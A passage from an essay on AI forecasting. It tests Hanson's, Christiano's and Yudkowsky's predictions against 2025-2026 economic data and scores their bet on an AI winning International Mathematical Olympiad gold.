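A single quarter's growth is also a poor guide, because the figures vary widely and are later revised. Brown's chart shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) gives 2.2% for the second quarter of 2026 and reports that the government raised its third-quarter figure from 3.4% to 4.3%. Part of that increase came from new price data that changed the government's estimate of real investment in software, rather than from new evidence of an AI boom.

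Investment in AI can raise growth before AI makes anyone more productive, because building a data center adds to output. Output per hour is a better measure of whether machines are taking over work. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that it grew 2.1% over the previous year, at the low end of the range of growth rates for the past two years. Workforce participation is harder to interpret, because it also changes as the population ages and people study for longer. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may also find other jobs, which would leave participation unchanged. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson suggested tracking the automation of US jobs, which would avoid this last problem.

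So far the figures fit Hanson's slow-diffusion argument well, but they provide much less evidence about whether human-level AI will arrive as late as he forecast. His other economic forecast, that the AI boom would end soon, had not come true by November 2026, when rising investment was still adding to growth.

### The odds on a gold medal

The argument about sudden progress continued in 2021 between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, but he expected progress to be gradual. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes him as saying that a weaker AI would make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year, probably years before any AI could make it grow by 100%.

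Yudkowsky thought the world economy was more likely to double within four years, while people were still in control, on Christiano's view than on his own. He doubted that AI would transform the economy so visibly before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Such a doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. Growth in 2026 was nowhere near this, but Christiano hadn't predicted it for 2026, and Hanson's view also implied ordinary growth. Three quite different theories therefore fit the same economic data.

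Christiano and Yudkowsky found one question with an early deadline, whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of a gold medal at 8% and the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

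Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google's model scored 35 points out of 42 within the normal time limit, and that the competition's graders marked its answers. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reports that OpenAI also tested its model under exam conditions, with no tools or internet. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest.

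Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability Christiano did, which earns him one bit of credit on the usual logarithmic scale. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because both men expected that outcome. On the scale from Tetlock's tournament, where lower is better, Yudkowsky scores 1.41 and Christiano 1.69. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.5. A play-money prediction market on the question stood at 58% before one reader bet it down to 40%, and either probability scores much better than both men's forecasts.

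Christiano had said beforehand that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extend, and he thought the outcome would reveal little about whether progress in AI is gradual. But he also said a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. To update that much, he would have to consider the medal a little over twice as likely if a sudden takeoff was coming as if it wasn't, which seems a lot for a result he had called mostly uninformative about continuity.

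The choice of problems that year also helped the AI models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that a respected coach rated the difficulty of the five problems they solved between 5 and 25, and that of the sixth at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had included so many problems rated 25 or below. Earlier models could already solve problems about as hard as the five, though less reliably. Christiano had foreseen that the problems might favor AI. He thought it was twice as likely to win gold as to solve the hardest problem, partly because it could attempt four contests, one of which might happen to suit it.

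Whether progress was gradual depends on whether one measures ability or its effects. Google's systems solved four problems in 2024, earning a silver medal, and five in 2025, a seemingly steady improvement. A year later AI was solving famous open problems at a rate that nobody could have projected from the human record. As with the planes of 1919, the ability had grown for years but had little effect on the record until it was good enough to compete. In a case like this, Christiano, who expected ability to grow steadily, and Yudkowsky, who expected sudden effects, can both be right.

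### Separating the methods from the forecasters

Hanson's late dates for AI are evidence against the trends he chose more than against extending trends in general. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that he wanted to see concrete outside-view models in which AI came soon. By 2026 several existed, based on the length of task AI can complete or on AI companies' revenue. Choosing among trends is hard, which partly excuses Hanson but is still a weakness of forecasting by extending them.

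Yudkowsky's record is equally hard to attribute to his method. He gave a chance of over 10% to a sudden takeover and, without much research, 16% to the gold medal, but the weak inside view supports neither number. His forecasts that faster minds would speed up research and that Cotra's dates were too late do fit the method, and they have done better. But he reached the second partly through his own view of AI, so its success can't be credited wholly to the method.

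There are far too few cases to rank the methods. On a generous count, causal reasoning did better than trends on nuclear weapons, the stall in chip speeds around 2004 and mathematics in 2026, and worse on superconductors. If the two methods were equally likely to be right, causal reasoning would still do better in at least three of four cases 31% of the time. If one method were right in 70% of the cases where the two disagree, researchers would need about 37 independent cases to have a good chance of showing that it was more accurate than a coin flip.

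The four cases are also a biased sample, because the trend did break in each. People have made many causal arguments for breaks that never happened, and those arguments are easy to forget. A fair comparison would take old predictions that a trend was about to change, chosen without regard to the outcome, and compare each with a simple extension of the same trend. AI Impacts has assembled the data on 38 trends, but someone would still have to find the predictions.
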